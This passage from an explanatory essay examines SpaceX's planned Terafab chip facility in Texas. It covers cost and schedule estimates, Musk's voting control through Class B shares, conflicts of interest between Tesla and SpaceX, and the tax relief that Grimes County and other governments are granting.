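This would take about 130 fabs of that size and cost roughly $3.6 trillion, excluding memory. Because chips for robots and satellites will differ from Rubin, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Even so, $119 billion would pay for only a small fraction of a terawatt. Analysts made the same point in Reuters' *SpaceX files plan for $55 billion Terafab chip facility in Texas* (2026).

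Terafab's schedule is doubtful too. Wei's rule of three to five years is for TSMC, which has built many such plants. Even at that pace, a plant with newly laid foundations in September 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. SpaceX is more cautious in its tax applications than Musk is. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the company projects taxable property worth $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. At the IBS rate, even the 2029 amount would pay for only about 19,000 wafers a month of capacity.

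Bad forecasts do not always lead to bad decisions. If SpaceX builds one phase, learns that it cannot make good chips and stops, its mistake will be expensive but fairly ordinary. Intel, for example, has lost more than $16.8 billion on its foundry business.

### Founders who build what others will not

Ambitious founders have sometimes been right when established companies were too cautious. Morris Chang started TSMC when most chip companies manufactured the chips they designed, and Intel declined to invest. SpaceX landed and reused its rocket boosters while its larger competitors were still throwing theirs away. An investor who rejected every founder with unreasonable ambitions would have missed both companies.

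Past successes show that outsiders can sometimes build what the industry will not, but they are a poor guide to the odds for the next project, because projects that fail are less likely to become famous. Wuhan Hongxin, a Chinese foundry founded in 2017, planned to spend 128 billion yuan on advanced fabs and hired a former head of research at TSMC. It ran out of money, and in 2020 the local government took over its unfinished site.

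Musk's argument for building a fab is stronger than his record. In the earlier example, a foundry needed a 63% chance of high demand before it would build, but a company that also owned the businesses using its chips would need only 29%. If SpaceX and Tesla really need the chips, they could sensibly build a fab that TSMC would be right to refuse.

That argument holds only if their demand is real. SpaceX says that it and Tesla will together need more than a terawatt of chips, well above current world supply. Much of that demand is for robots that Tesla has yet to sell in large numbers and orbital data centres that do not exist yet. An independent foundry would check such a forecast before building. At Terafab, Musk leads both the companies making the forecast and the company building the fab.

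### Who can stop a founder

The ability to stop a project matters because a plan that is reasonable at the start can become foolish later. Suppose Terafab has an even chance of failing, and its owners will learn whether it will fail after spending $16.8 billion on the first phase. If they would stop in that case, the expected loss is $8.4 billion. If they would continue anyway and spend all $119 billion, the expected loss is $59.5 billion. The same plan is therefore much riskier when nobody can overrule an owner who wants to continue.

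By this test, Altman's plan was much less dangerous than it sounded. He needed money from investors, a chipmaker to run the fabs, and support from the American government. Any of them could refuse, and TSMC did. The weakest check was probably OpenAI's own board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Musk needs much less permission. When SpaceX filed for its share sale, he had 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Most of them came from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares sold to the public carry one. If a founder owns a fraction b of a company, all in Class B shares, and everyone else has Class A shares, the founder's share of the votes is

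10b / (10b + (1 − b))

This exceeds one half when b is above 1/11, so a founder could sell shares until he owned just over 9% of the company and still win every ordinary vote.

Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, so he would in effect have to dismiss himself, Wang and Binnie reported. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that Class B holders could also elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share existed. Shareholders must take most disputes with the company or Musk to private arbitration, without a jury or a class action, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). One investment manager told Sen, Kerber and McGee that these rules together created a "total lack of accountability".

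The usual defence is that investors knew all this when they bought their shares. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, states that Musk can decide matters that need shareholders' approval. Musk also has a great deal of his own money at risk. Fortune (2026) reports that overseers of several investment funds calculated that he owned 42% of the equity. If SpaceX paid for the whole first phase and lost it all, Musk's share of the loss would be about $7 billion and the other shareholders' almost $10 billion.

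This is a good defence for someone who chose to buy SpaceX shares, but weaker for people who save through index funds, which have to buy the companies in their index. Consent also covers only what investors knew at the time. People who bought in June knew that Terafab might fail, but they could not know how much SpaceX would spend on it, because the two partners had not yet agreed on the amount.

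Shareholders who cannot outvote Musk can still sell their shares. In August SpaceX reported capital spending of $18.4 billion for the second quarter, mostly on AI, when analysts had expected $13.2 billion. Its shares fell by 6% to 8% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026). A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money, which would restrain a company that had to sell new shares for each phase. But SpaceX had about $100 billion in cash in June, six times the cost of the first phase. Investors will have more influence over the later phases, when SpaceX may need to raise more money from them.

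Suppliers may be a stronger check on Musk. Terafab cannot make leading-edge chips without ASML's machines, and it would have great difficulty without Intel's process and experienced engineers. These suppliers can slow Musk down or refuse to take part, but they have no duty to protect SpaceX's shareholders, and ASML makes money on a machine even if the fab never earns anything.

Tesla's shareholders have a different problem. Musk can lose a vote at Tesla because it has only one class of share, but he is on both sides of any agreement between Tesla and SpaceX. If he owned 42% of SpaceX and 20% of Tesla, moving $1 billion of Terafab's costs from SpaceX to Tesla would make him $220 million better off. He may not intend to do this, but Tesla's investors would need independent directors to negotiate the split and publish it. Until there is an agreement, investors cannot judge whether the split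 is fair.

### When the public shares the cost

Residents of Grimes County did not choose to invest in Terafab. They and other taxpayers are supporting it mainly through tax relief.

| Government | Support | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Grimes County | Fixed payments in place of ordinary property tax for 35 years | Depends on how much SpaceX builds |
| Two school districts | Lower school taxes on up to four phases | $1.66 billion |
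| Texas | Cash grant | $30 million |
| United States | 35% investment tax credit | Up to $5.9 billion for the first phase |

*Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) reports the state grant, and the estimate for the schools is from Strategic Partnerships. The federal figure is based on the whole first phase qualifying for the credit, which is unlikely because the site may include gas power plants and AI facilities. But SpaceX had poured foundations well before the credit's deadline at the end of 2026, so even partial eligibility could be worth far more than all the local support.

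Grimes County commissioners approved their part of the tax break four to one in June, after hours of mostly critical comments from residents. SpaceX will pay $10 million initially and then $20 million a year, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026). That is a lot for a county with a yearly budget of about $38 million. But the Comptroller estimates that, at the normal rate, SpaceX would owe the county $57 million in 2032 for one part of the second phase alone. David Tullos, the commissioner who voted against, said the process felt more like "a capitulation" than a negotiation. He also pointed out that $20 million will be worth much less in 35 years. At 2.5% inflation, it would buy what $8.4 million buys today.

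The county loses tax revenue under the deal only if SpaceX would have built the plant there without it. The Comptroller found that SpaceX would not have built in Texas without the deal, based partly on confidential information from the company. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the county had no independent economic study to check that finding.

Property-tax relief also costs the public little if Terafab fails early, because a fab that SpaceX never builds would not have paid tax anyway. The federal credit is similar, since a company can generally claim it only after spending its own money. Taxpayers have more to lose if the fab opens and then closes after SpaceX has collected the credit. The county and its schools could also spend money on roads and classrooms for workers who then leave. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX can end the county agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice and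 would have to repay at most three years of the tax it had saved, minus its payments to the county.

A much larger failure could expose people who never agreed to the risk to losses, as Marcus feared. A government might rescue a chip project whose collapse threatened banks and pension funds, whatever its founder had promised. Altman rejected government guarantees for OpenAI's data centres in the 2025 dispute, but a government in a financial crisis would make its own decision. Terafab's first phase, at $16.8 billion, is far too small to create that danger. SpaceX could lose the whole amount and still have most of the cash it held in June.
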